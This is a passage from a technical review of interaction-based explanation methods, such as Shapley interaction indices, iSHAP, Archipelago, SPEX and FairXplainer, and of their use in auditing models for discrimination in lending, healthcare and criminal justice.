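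Bordt and von Luxburg restore efficiency by correcting the values of smaller groups each time the order rises, using coefficients known as Bernoulli numbers. The "n" in n-Shapley values is the order, not the number of features. When the order equals the number of features, nothing is left to redistribute, and if the features are also independent, the result is the functional ANOVA of the previous section, evaluated for one applicant.

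Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep the efficiency axiom and add an interaction distribution axiom. The new axiom applies when a value function is nonzero only if every member of some group is present. It assigns zero to every smaller group below the top order, and the top-order groups share the rest. The index corresponds to a truncated Taylor series, with the top order as the remainder term.

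Faith-Shap also keeps efficiency, and it adds faithfulness, which requires that for every set S, the numbers for the groups inside S add up as closely as possible to v(S). It finds these numbers by weighted regression, giving a set of s features a weight proportional to (n − 1)/[C(n, s)·s·(n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set. At order one, the solution is the Shapley value.

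A fifth candidate, the Banzhaf interaction index, weights every set T of other features equally. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, prefer it because when two features are merged, the merged feature's score is the sum of their individual scores. Shapley values lack this property, so splitting an address into street and postcode can change the total credit it gets.

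These differences disappear if the model has no interactions above the chosen order and the analyst sets features from outside, in the sense explained below. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap then all return the model's own terms. In the lender example, every index in the table assigns the pair −0.1 for a part-time woman.

When larger interactions exist, each index gives awkward results in some cases. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least two of three criteria and counts unknown criteria as unmet. For an applicant who meets all three, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 and the triple −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the index with this example because the majority rule seems to depend entirely on interaction. Their own index gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap at order two also gives each pair 0, and it gives each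 single criterion 1/3.

Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the output, but each pair subtracts 0.2 through friction, so with all eleven present the output is 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor at order two gives every person and every pair zero, because one person alone produces nothing and the total divided among the pairs is also zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to construct the example. Neither example is far-fetched, and I see no index that performs best on both.

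### Three features and no informative pair

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which no pair of features helps predict the output. Three yes-or-no features are independent, each present half of the time, and the output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if an odd number of them are present. If a lender approved loans this way, every group defined by one or two of the features would have an approval rate of 50%, but four of the eight combinations of all three would always be refused.

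Knowing one or two features leaves the expected output at 1/2, so v is 0 until all three are known. It then jumps to +1/2 for an approved applicant or −1/2 for a refused one. For any pair, δ is 0 when the third feature is unknown and ±1/2 when it is known. The Shapley interaction index puts a weight of 1/2 on the second case and gives each pair ±1/4. For an approved applicant, the indices at order two are:

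| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/6 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/12 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/12 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Aghilar and colleagues state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the pairs zero. That is true if the analyst computes the indices up to order three, where the triple gets the whole 1/2. At order two, the indices don't assign values to triples, so efficiency requires the 1/2 to go to smaller groups.

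A pair of features can therefore have a nonzero interaction even if it affects the prediction only in combination with a third feature. For example, an auditor might read the 1/4 as evidence of discrimination against women with low incomes, when their approval rate is the same as everyone else's. The harm would fall on those who also have, or lack, the third trait.

One check is to raise the order and see whether the pairwise values change. Bordt and von Luxburg note that n-Shapley values change with the order only if the model contains interactions among larger groups of features. Many of the ordinary models they tested did. A random forest trained on US census data to predict income relied on interactions of very high order. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcomes of similar past cases, had even more of them and was often less accurate than a model with no interactions. So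 high-order interactions may reflect the type of model more than anything about the people in the data.

The check takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs v for every subset of features. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) uses sampling to approximate Shapley-based indices of any order, but estimates from samples can be imprecise or wrong. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover known interactions from up to a million samples. They could measure a three-feature interaction precisely, but with a reasonable number of samples they could only detect a seven-feature one. With too few samples, they also found interactions among smaller groups that were not in the function. The next section covers how to choose which groups to examine.

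### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that one signed number per pair cannot describe how features cooperate, and they replace it with three numbers per feature. Their method keeps the features in a set C at the applicant's values, fills in the others at random, and measures the model's average error L(C) against the known outcome. The gain from adding feature i is L(C) − L(C ∪ {i}). Three quantities follow:

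- The unique part, U, is the smallest gain that the feature brings in any context C.
- The redundant part, R, is the gain when nothing else is known, minus U.
- The synergistic part, S, is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when nothing else is known.

In the exclusive-or example, the expected squared error stays at 1/2 until all three features are known, then falls to 0. Each feature's gain is therefore 1/2 when the other two are known and 0 otherwise, so U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2. At the bank that accepts either a high income or a guarantor, income has U = 0, R = 1/4 and S = 0 for an applicant with both, because knowing the income reduces the error only if the guarantor is unknown. For the woman who works part-time in the lender example, with her actual score as the outcome, sex has U = 0.04, R = 0 and S = 0.04. Half of its largest gain is available without knowing her hours,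 and the rest requires knowing them.

The split is easier to read than a pair score of ±1/4, but it loses information that an audit needs. The triple is the same for approved and refused applicants because it measures error, not the direction of the effect. It also does not show which other features a feature interacts with. The paper has a separate synergy score for pairs, defined as the largest joint gain in any context, but in the exclusive-or this gives every pair 1/2, which can be misread in the same way as the ±1/4. Shapley-Taylor up to order three identifies the group and keeps the sign, so the exclusive-or is a better argument against stopping at pairs than against signed numbers. The paper states that its theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

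In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the method found a component whose effect would have been missed by testing one component at a time. The features were ten attention heads, which are components that pass information between words, and the task was to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. With ten heads, the researchers could test all 1,024 subsets. One head barely changed the gap between the two names' scores when it was the only one active (−0.02), but it improved the gap by 0.44 in its most favourable context. With more features, the method has to sample subsets, and U then tends to be too high because the sample may omit the least favourable context.

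### Gradients, baselines and contexts

Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, uses derivatives instead of averaging over subsets. It starts from a baseline input that stands for "no signal", moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the second derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j along the way. This derivative measures how much the slope for one feature changes with the other. The analyst needs access to the model's gradients, which an outside auditor rarely has. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) note in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* that the method also does not apply to networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU is flat up to a threshold and a straight line after it, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The problem is worse for decision trees, which are common in credit scoring, because their outputs move in steps.

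Tsang and colleagues propose Archipelago, which needs only the model's outputs. It separates whether features interact from what they contribute together, which interaction indices combine. In the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the words "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction under Shapley-Taylor, because the second negative word adds less than it would alone. A reader could take this to mean that the pair makes the review more favourable. Archipelago instead reports the total effect of inserting both words into an otherwise empty sentence, φ(I) = f(x_I, baseline elsewhere) − f(baseline), which is negative.

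To detect interactions, Archipelago computes the contrast for each pair of features twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. It squares and averages the results, then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. The number of queries grows only with the square of the number of features. For the exclusive-or, with an applicant who has all three traits and a baseline with none, the two contrasts are +2 and −2. Squaring stops them from cancelling, so the three pairs merge into one group, which gets its full effect of 1.

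In tests on four artificial functions, Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. On three of these functions, which contained interactions of up to 20 features, the competing methods that could run scored between 0.50 and 0.78 (0.5 is chance). However, Archipelago's designers chose the functions to suit the two contexts. The method assumes that no interaction of more than three features requires a mixture of actual and baseline values. Its merging step can also group features that don't all interact with each other. If A interacts with B and B with C, all three end up in one group even if no interaction involves all of them.

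For the lender, a natural baseline is a full-time man. A full-time woman differs from him only in sex and gets 0, so the misleading −0.05 disappears. A part-time woman gets −0.4 for the combination. This resembles a discrimination claim, which usually compares the claimant with someone else. Choosing the baseline therefore also chooses the comparator, and that choice needs a justification.

### Setting a feature or observing it

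All of the Shapley-based indices take v as given. When features are correlated, there are two common ways to define it. The interventional version fixes the features in S at the applicant's values and draws the others from the population regardless of S. The observational version averages the model's output over people who actually share the applicant's values for S. Before subtracting the average output, the two are:

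interventional: E[f(x_S, X_rest)]  observational: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose that in some dataset every woman works part-time and every man full-time, in equal numbers, so that one column is a perfect copy of the other. The model ignores sex and gives 0.8 to full-timers and 0.4 to part-timers. The average is 0.6. For a part-time woman:

| | v(sex) | v(hours) | v(both) | Shapley value, sex | Shapley value, hours | Interaction |
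|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Observational | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The model uses only one feature, yet the observational version gives half of the credit to another and reports an interaction. A second model that ignores hours and gives 0.8 to men and 0.4 to women would have exactly the same observational row, because the two models agree on everyone in the data. Its interventional attributions for hours and sex would be swapped. An analyst who used only the observational version could not tell a rule about hours from open sex discrimination. Bordt and von Luxburg show more generally that the observational version is certain to recover an additive model's terms only if the features are independent.

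Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum give a causal argument for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. The characteristics may cause one another or share causes, but the model computes its output from the entered values alone, and changing one entry does not change the others. There is therefore no confounding to correct for, so the right way to remove a feature is to draw its value from the population without conditioning on the other features. Conditioning would treat the entered values as evidence about each other, which is irrelevant to how the model uses them.

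Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know which inputs drive the decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity wants to learn about the genes. If two genes are nearly always active together, the model may use only one of them, chosen more or less arbitrarily. An interventional explanation would then give the other gene no credit, even though it may be the one that matters biologically. An observational explanation would share the credit between the two genes.

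A discrimination audit can use both versions. Only the interventional one shows whether the model uses sex, which matters for direct discrimination. For indirect discrimination, the observational v(sex) of −0.2 is informative because it measures how far women's average score is below the overall average. The Shapley formula splits it into shares of −0.1, which are harder to defend because they depend on how many correlated columns the dataset contains.

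Like partial dependence, the interventional version feeds the model inputs that don't occur in the data, such as full-time women in this example. Aghilar and colleagues answer that the model's behaviour on such inputs is part of what the method is meant to measure. The two models in the example differ only in how they would treat part-time men and full-time women, so the difference will matter once someone from either group applies.

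The interventional version supports causal claims about the model's output. Each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the average effect of entering the applicant's own value for feature i instead of a random person's, while the features in S stay at her values. The analyst sets the inputs, so this is an experiment on the model and needs no assumptions about how the data arose. However, a Shapley value averages several such effects and may not match the one in dispute, as with the full-time woman's −0.05. Before claiming that her sex did or did not change her score, an auditor should submit her application twice, changing only the entry for sex.

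Such a claim is about changing entries on a form. If a woman who works part-time actually moved to full-time work, her income would probably change too, and the model might respond to both changes. Some versions of the Shapley value account for these indirect effects, but they require a causal diagram of the world, which we can't get by querying the model.

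## Searching for the groups of features that interact

An interaction index can give a number to every group of features, but a model with d features has 2^d groups. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) lists all the n-Shapley values for one forecast of bike rentals from ten features, and 751 of the 1,024 groups have a nonzero value. Such a list is too long to be readable, and computing it becomes infeasible beyond a few dozen features. A practical method has to choose which groups to test and which to report, and either choice can leave out a harmful combination.

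### How iSHAP divides the features

Xu and colleagues' method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups that don't overlap, so that the prediction is roughly the sum of the groups' effects. Ten features can be divided in 115,975 ways. After shifting the model's outputs so that they average zero, iSHAP looks for the division with the lowest value of

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ Σ |S|(|S| − 1)/2

where both sums run over the groups S. The first part is the squared error from treating the groups as additive. The second part charges λ for every pair of features that share a group. Without this charge, putting all the features into one group would always win, because its error is zero.

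For a woman whom the hypothetical lender marks down for working part-time, the shifted output is −0.3. Sex and hours as separate features add up to −0.2, with a squared error of 0.01. Grouping them removes the error but adds a penalty of λ. Xu and colleagues used λ = 0.005 in their simulations, and with that value iSHAP would group the two features. If the lender took only 0.2 off part-time women's scores instead of 0.4, however, the squared error of the separate features would be 0.0025. That is less than the penalty, so iSHAP would report sex and hours separately, at −0.075 each. The analyst's choice of λ therefore determines how large an unfair combined effect must be before iSHAP reports the features as a group.

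To avoid trying every division, iSHAP starts with a statistical test for each pair:

1. It makes random copies of the person's record. In each copy, every feature has a 50% chance of keeping the person's value and otherwise takes a value from the data. The model then scores all the copies.
2. For features i and j, it sorts the scores by whether the copy kept both values, only i, only j or neither.
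3. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares averages without assuming equal variances, to check whether the "only i" and "only j" averages add up to the same total as the "both" and "neither" averages.
4. If the totals differ significantly (α = 0.01 in the simulations), it draws a line between i and j in a graph.
5. It searches for the best division, allowing features to share a group only if a path of lines connects them. The exact version tries every division that meets this condition. The greedy version starts with single features and keeps merging the two groups that improve the score most, until no merger helps.
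6. It computes Shapley values with the groups as the players, and reports each group's interaction as v(S) minus the sum of its members' separate values.

The same copies serve for all the pairs, so testing more pairs does not require more queries.

The paper defines the interaction of a pair with the opposite sign from δ in the previous section, so the part-time woman's −0.1 becomes +0.1, even though the combination hurts her. The sign does not affect a test of whether the value is zero, and the interactions iSHAP reports for whole groups have the usual sign. Comparing pair values from different software requires checking which sign convention each program uses.

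### Tests on planted groups and real models

Xu and colleagues first built artificial models with 4 to 100 features and known interactions. They scored each explanation by F1, which combines the share of reported groups that are real with the share of real groups that the method reports. For models with up to ten features, n-Shapley values finished within the limit of ten minutes per explanation, but iSHAP recovered both whole groups and pairs more accurately. The greedy version of iSHAP did about as well as the exact one. Whole-group accuracy fell as the number of features rose, partly because a group with one member missing gets no credit. Including the pairwise test raised F1 by 47% for the greedy search and 20% for the exact one, and cut the exact search's run time by 95%. None of the planted groups overlapped, as iSHAP assumes, but groups in real models may.

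A second experiment tested how well explanations predict the model's output for new cases. The researchers created hybrids of two real records, taking each feature from one or the other at random, and predicted the output by adding up the contributions from the two records' explanations. On a credit dataset, iSHAP reached an R² of 0.9, against 0.6 to 0.7 for ordinary Shapley values, n-Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. However, iSHAP gives only one number per group of features, so the researchers redrew any hybrid that split a group between the two records. A discrimination audit typically changes only an applicant's sex, which splits any group containing sex and other features, so the 0.9 doesn't measure how accurately iSHAP predicts the effect of that change.

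On an ordinary laptop, the exact version explained models with up to 32 features within an hour, and the greedy version handled hundreds. The n-Shapley software was limited to 16. A user study in the later conference paper, *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cueppers and Vreeken, 2025), suggests that people find iSHAP's explanations more interpretable and trustworthy than the alternatives, which makes it more important to know what the explanations leave out.

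### Race in a Covid-19 model

Xu and colleagues also trained a random forest on 1,540 hospitalised Covid-19 patients to predict survival. They examined its correct prediction that a 55-year-old Black man with hypertension and diabetes would survive. His Shapley values were +28.1 percentage points for age, −3.6 for diabetes and +7.1 for hypertension, although hypertension is a known risk factor. iSHAP put the three features in one group, where their separate effects contributed 10.2 points and their interaction contributed 18.6. The researchers' explanation is that diabetes and hypertension reduce predicted survival much less at 55 than among the older patients who make up most of the data. A second group contained the absence of coronary artery disease and the absence of high blood lipids, which contributed 4.5 points separately and 1.9 through their interaction.

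Race had a Shapley value of only +0.9 points. But the full listing, which covers every group of up to four of the 16 features, has 2,516 entries, and race is in five of the 13 largest:

| Group | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Race alone | +2.6 |
| Age, race | −4.1 |
| Age, race, hypertension | +7.5 |
| Age, race, diabetes | +6.5 |
| Age, race, hypertension, diabetes | −9.0 |
| Age, race, diabetes, coronary artery disease | +4.2 |

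The Shapley value is small because these terms mostly cancel. Race's own term of +2.6 counts in full, while the 15 pair terms that contain race add up to −8.7 and count at half weight, or about −4.3. The larger groups must then contribute about +2.6 to bring the total to 0.9.

iSHAP put race in neither group, so it reported race alone, with an interaction of 0. An auditor might conclude that the model did not combine race with anything for this patient, but the explanation doesn't show that. The interaction of a single feature is always zero, because the formula subtracts its value from itself. Each feature can also be in only one group. To appear together with age, race would have had to join hypertension and diabetes as well, which adds three pairs to the penalty. At λ = 0.005, that pays off only if it removes a squared error of at least 0.015, which corresponds to an error of about 12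 percentage points.

The full listing does not prove unfair treatment either, because large terms with opposite signs are common in random forests and their sum may be harmless. The auditor can still conclude that race deserves a direct check, made by rerunning the patient's record with only race changed and repeating this for patients of other ages and with other conditions. The check takes seconds, while the full listing took 30 minutes for this one patient.

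Xu and colleagues write that iSHAP could be used to discover unfair interactions in a black-box model, but they stress that its explanations are not causal statements about the data-generating process. The group of age, hypertension and diabetes is therefore a finding about the random forest, not about the disease.

### Effects that cancel

iSHAP's pairwise test has a blind spot because it averages over contexts. Take the bank from the previous section that approves anyone who meets at least two of three criteria. For an applicant who meets all three, δ for any two criteria is +1 if the third is unknown, and so counts as unmet, and −1 if it is known. The average is zero for all three pairs, and the graph has no lines.

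iSHAP would then report three separate features at 1/3 each. By its own objective this is a bad explanation. The three separate values v({i}) are all zero, so the squared error is 1, whereas a single group would cost only 0.015 at λ = 0.005. The best division loses because the test has already excluded it.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can wrongly eliminate pairs whose interactions average to zero, and they hope to develop a definition that distinguishes different distributions of effects. Archipelago, described in the previous section, squares the contrasts before averaging them, so positive and negative values don't cancel out.

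Large groups are hard to detect even when no effects cancel. If ten features matter only when all ten are known, a given pair shows an interaction only in the one copy in 256 that keeps the other eight values. The t-test may therefore miss an effect that is large for the applicant.

### False discoveries

Testing many pairs also produces false interactions. The Covid-19 model's 16 features form 120 pairs, and iSHAP's published algorithm doesn't adjust for the number of tests. At α = 0.01, the tests would find 1.2 interactions per explanation on average even if the model had none, though the penalty later removes some of them. The problem grows when an auditor examines many people. Race is in 15 of the pairs, so if the tests were independent, they would find at least one false interaction with race for about 14% of patients, or about 215 of the 1,540.

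The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are false. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Diamond. For every real feature, the researchers generate a "knockoff", a dummy feature with the same correlations with the other features but no extra information about the outcome. They train a model on both kinds of feature and rank all the pairs. Pairs that include a knockoff cannot be real interactions, so their positions in the ranking show how many false pairs to expect at any cut-off.

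Before ranking pairs of features, Diamond subtracts the features' separate effects from the interaction scores. Many interaction measures give high scores to two features that are each important, whether or not they interact. Real features are more often important than knockoffs, so without this correction, pairs of real features would score higher than pairs with knockoffs even in an additive model.

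Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten artificial functions, using 20,000 records and 30 features, of which only ten mattered. Diamond kept the false discovery rate at the target of 0.2 for every type of model they tried. Three simpler procedures did not, including two that applied standard corrections to p-values obtained by shuffling the data. Diamond remained reliable with badly made knockoffs, though it then missed more real interactions. The artificial features were independent, which makes the task easier than it is with most real data. A target of 0.2 allows one in five reported interactions to be false, which is acceptable for choosing what to investigate but not for making an accusation.

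Diamond can show which interactions matter in a dataset, but it requires training a new model with twice as many features, so it cannot audit a bank's existing model that outsiders can only query. For such a model, false discoveries are easier to deal with than missed interactions. If a search suggests a group of three yes-or-no features, the auditor can submit all eight combinations for each of many applicants and compare the scores, but there is no comparable check for a group that the search missed.

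### Reading interactions from a network's weights

An early way to avoid listing every possible group was to use the weights of a neural network to find likely ones. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) explains that features in such a network can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit, one of the intermediate calculations between input and output. Its method, neural interaction detection, therefore looks for features with large weights into the same unit and tests only the top candidate groups of each size.

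The method requires access to a model's weights, but it can also work on a substitute network trained to imitate the model. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, applied it this way to models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. They switched off random features in one record, collected the model's predictions for 5,000 altered copies, and trained a small network to reproduce those predictions. Because the switching is random, the copies' features are uncorrelated, which removes a common source of false interactions. With 256 units in the first layer and 39 features, the search needs on the order of 10,000 tests, compared with 550 billion possible groups.

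Tsang and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 records and counted how often each interaction appeared, which took less than an hour on a server with two graphics processors. The counts also guard against false discoveries, since a random combination is unlikely to recur in hundreds of records. But ranking by frequency gives a low rank to interactions that affect few people. An auditor concerned about a small minority would have to run the search within that group.

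### Sparse search in language models

For a language model, the features may be the hundreds of words in a text. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately count "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from the two together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for such combinations by masking different sets of words and recording how the output changes. They describe the output as a sum of coefficients, one for each group T:

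F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S)

The sum runs over all sets S of the n words, and f(S) is the output for the mask that S describes. For a pair, this coefficient is a quarter of the average δ that iSHAP tests for. A text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 coefficients, but almost all tend to be close to zero, and the large ones usually involve fewer than five words.

This sparsity reduces the number of queries. SPEX arranges its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and it can calculate the total of each bin without knowing the individual coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one, and the bin's total is then approximately that coefficient. To identify its group, SPEX systematically changes all the masks and queries the model again. Each change either flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in the group. The pattern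 of flips therefore identifies the group, and SPEX uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications to read the pattern despite noise. It then accounts for the coefficients already found, which helps to separate those that shared a bin.

With Kang and colleagues' settings, the whole procedure needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n queries for n words. That is about 38,000 queries for 1,000 words, which can form more than 8 trillion groups of five. Earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 features. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions.

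Tens of thousands of queries is still a lot for explaining one output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold by relying on a second regularity. In the language and image-captioning models it examined, when a large group of features was important, smaller groups within it usually were too. Removing one feature from a group with one of the largest coefficients gave another such group more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees suit this pattern because they add one split at a time. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on random masks, fits trees to the outputs and calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The total time fell by a factor of about three for a small model and five for a larger one.

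Neither regularity is guaranteed, and discrimination could violate the second. One example is the exclusive-or rule from the previous section, explained relative to a baseline applicant who has none of the three traits. Its only nonzero coefficients are the average and the one for all three traits together. SPEX can find this interaction because it does not need smaller groups as clues, but the trees in ProxySPEX would have nothing to guide their first split. The published tests used film reviews, questions about Wikipedia articles and other texts, and image captions, so they provide little evidence of how often models used to judge people contain such patterns.

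### Regression and tree approximations

Most models that score people have tens of features, and two methods from 2026 are well suited to that size. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting an additive function to the model's outputs for random sets of known features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends this regression with interaction terms that the analyst chooses. The method must query the model more times than the regression has terms. With 20 features, there are 210 terms with all pairs included and 1,350 with all triples as well. With 100 features, there are 5,050 and 166,750.

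PolySHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP whenever it included interactions. But its final step divides each interaction equally among its members, which brings back the problem of having one number per feature, so an auditor should keep the fitted interaction terms. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that if KernelSHAP queries every set together with its complement, a common trick, its Shapley values are exactly those of PolySHAP with all the pairs. Many people therefore already get part of this gain in accuracy without knowing it. But this method doesn't produce the pair terms, so it helps only people who want single-feature values.

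*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) instead fits decision trees and calculates their interactions exactly. Its method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors across 54 datasets than ProxySPEX and a version of KernelSHAP for interactions, often by orders of magnitude. But the trees only approximate the real model. If two features never appear on the same path through a tree, their calculated interaction is exactly zero, even if the real model has one.

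ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the difference between the model and the trees. Without the correction, an auditor measures only the interactions in the trees. The correction is noisy, with variance proportional to n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the group. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With 100 features and groups of three, it would need far more than 10,000 queries. A typical lending model has few enough features to make correcting pairs worthwhile.

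An auditor investigating direct discrimination can also limit the search to groups that contain a protected attribute. One hundred features form 166,650 pairs and triples, but only 4,950 include sex. PolySHAP can include just those interactions in its regression. However, the omitted interactions can distort the remaining terms, so the auditor still has to confirm any suspicious group by changing the applicants' entries and querying the model itself.

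## Dividing a gap between groups among features and their combinations

An interaction in a model is evidence of discrimination only if it affects how groups of people fare. Several methods therefore start from a gap between groups, such as the statistical parity gap, and divide it among features and their combinations.

### Averaging attributions within each group

The simplest method computes Shapley values for everyone, averages each feature's Shapley values within each group, and subtracts one group's averages from the other's. These differences add up to the gap between the groups' average scores, because each person's Shapley values add up to their score minus the overall average.

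For the hypothetical lender, who marks down only part-time women, this gives −0.2 for sex and zero for hours. The values for hours are +0.15 for full-time women and −0.15 for part-time women, which cancel, and the men's values also cancel. Reporting the pair as a separate term does not help, because that term is +0.1 for full-time women and −0.1 for part-time women, so it also averages to zero. In any model with independent features, a pair term averages to zero at every value of either feature, so an interaction with sex cannot contribute to the average gap between the sexes.

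Comparing attributions can also give the wrong answer about whether a gap exists. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's attributions can be related to group membership when its output is not, and the reverse. Suppose a lender gives one point for savings and one for a steady job, and approves only people with two points. In group A, half the people have both and half have neither. In group B, half have only savings and half have only a steady job. The attributions for each feature have the same distribution in both groups, but the lender approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

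### Fairness influence functions

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, split variances instead of averages. If a model approves a fraction p of a group, the variance of its yes-or-no decisions within the group is p(1 − p). Dividing by the refusal rate, 1 − p, gives back p. The gap between the most and least favoured groups is therefore a difference of two scaled variances:

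p_max − p_min = V_max/(1 − p_max) − V_min/(1 − p_min)

Functional ANOVA then splits each group's variance among sets of features. The fairness influence function of a set S takes the part of the variance assigned to S in the most and least favoured groups, divides each part by that group's refusal rate, and subtracts the least favoured group's result from the most favoured group's. A positive value supposedly means that S widens the gap, and a negative value that S narrows it.

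Ghosh and colleagues estimate these shares with an algorithm called FairXplainer:

1. It takes the model's decisions for one of the two groups and approximates them by a constant plus a smooth curve for each feature and a smooth surface for each pair.
2. It fits these components one at a time, each to whatever the others leave unexplained, and repeats until they stop changing.
3. It measures how strongly each component varies together with the model's decisions. This covariance replaces the variance because real features are correlated, and it can be negative.
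4. It does the same for the other group, scales the results by the refusal rates, and subtracts.

The main example is an invented health insurer whose decision tree uses fitness and income but not age. Applicants with a fitness of at least 0.61 need an income of 0.29, and everyone else needs 0.69. The young are fitter on average and the elderly are richer. A second tree lowers the income threshold for less fit applicants from 0.69 to 0.55.

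| | Young approved | Elderly approved | Gap | Fitness | Income | Pair | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.530 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.055 | 0.507 |
| Second tree | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.322 | −0.388 | 0.070 | 0.004 |

The shares for the first tree add up to slightly less than the gap because of estimation error. The second tree nearly eliminates the gap, and Ghosh and colleagues take the negative share for income as confirmation that the lower threshold offsets the effect of fitness. The large shares that remain also show that equal approval rates can hide different reasons for approval in the two groups.

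They also trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. It predicted reoffending more often for non-Caucasian than for Caucasian defendants, with a gap of 0.174. FairXplainer's shares add up to 0.145:

| Feature or pair | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Number of prior crimes | 0.100 |
| Sex and age | −0.077 |
| Sex and severity of the charge | −0.040 |
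| Age and number of prior crimes | 0.026 |
| Age | 0.015 |
| Juvenile felonies and severity of the charge | 0.013 |
| Sex and juvenile misdemeanours | 0.012 |
| Everything else | 0.096 |

Sex alone has a share of about zero, so a list of single features would have missed its role in the pairs. But "everything else" is almost as large as the top entry. A standard logistic regression is also additive in the log-odds, so the pair terms must come from turning scores into yes-or-no predictions or from correlations between features.

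### How accurate the shares are

Averaged Shapley values for the same COMPAS model added up to 0.416, more than twice the true gap. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets by how far the sum of the shares was from the true gap. These are the median errors for two of the four types of model:

| Dataset | Logistic regression: Shapley | Single features | With pairs | Decision tree: Shapley | Single features | With pairs |
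|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 2.018 | 0.218 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.396 | 0.079 |
| German Credit | 0.361 | 0.205 | timed out | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 0.468 | 0.118 | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Adult (US census) | 2.751 | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.146 | 0.081 |

Support vector machines gave results similar to those for logistic regression. For neural networks, FairXplainer with pairs had median errors of at most 0.053, while the Shapley software often exceeded the 300-second limit.

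I doubt the large errors show a weakness of Shapley values. Exact Shapley values must add up to the gap in whatever output they explain, and a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. An error of 2.751 therefore suggests that the software was explaining a different output, probably the log-odds. For decision trees, where this problem is less likely to arise, Shapley values were more accurate than FairXplainer on all four datasets.

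The comparison also tests only the sum of the shares. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true individual shares for real data. For some indirect evidence, they set one coefficient at a time to zero in a logistic regression and recorded how the gap changed. On COMPAS and Adult, these changes correlated better with their method's single-feature shares than with the Shapley shares, especially for the most influential features.

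The results for the Titanic data are less encouraging. A neural network's survival predictions differed by 0.83 between the sexes. The shares of this gap include −0.935 for sex combined with one port of embarkation, −0.752 for sex with fare, and 3.212 for all the combinations not listed. Sex does not vary among women or among men, so by the method's definition every share that involves sex should be zero. These numbers must be errors of the fitting procedure, although the total of 0.769 looks plausible.

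### What the shares measure

Shares can be misleading even when estimated perfectly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if a model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, every share is zero, because decisions do not vary within either group. They consider this a special case in which the protected attribute alone is responsible. But the shares are supposed to add up to the gap, which is 1 here.

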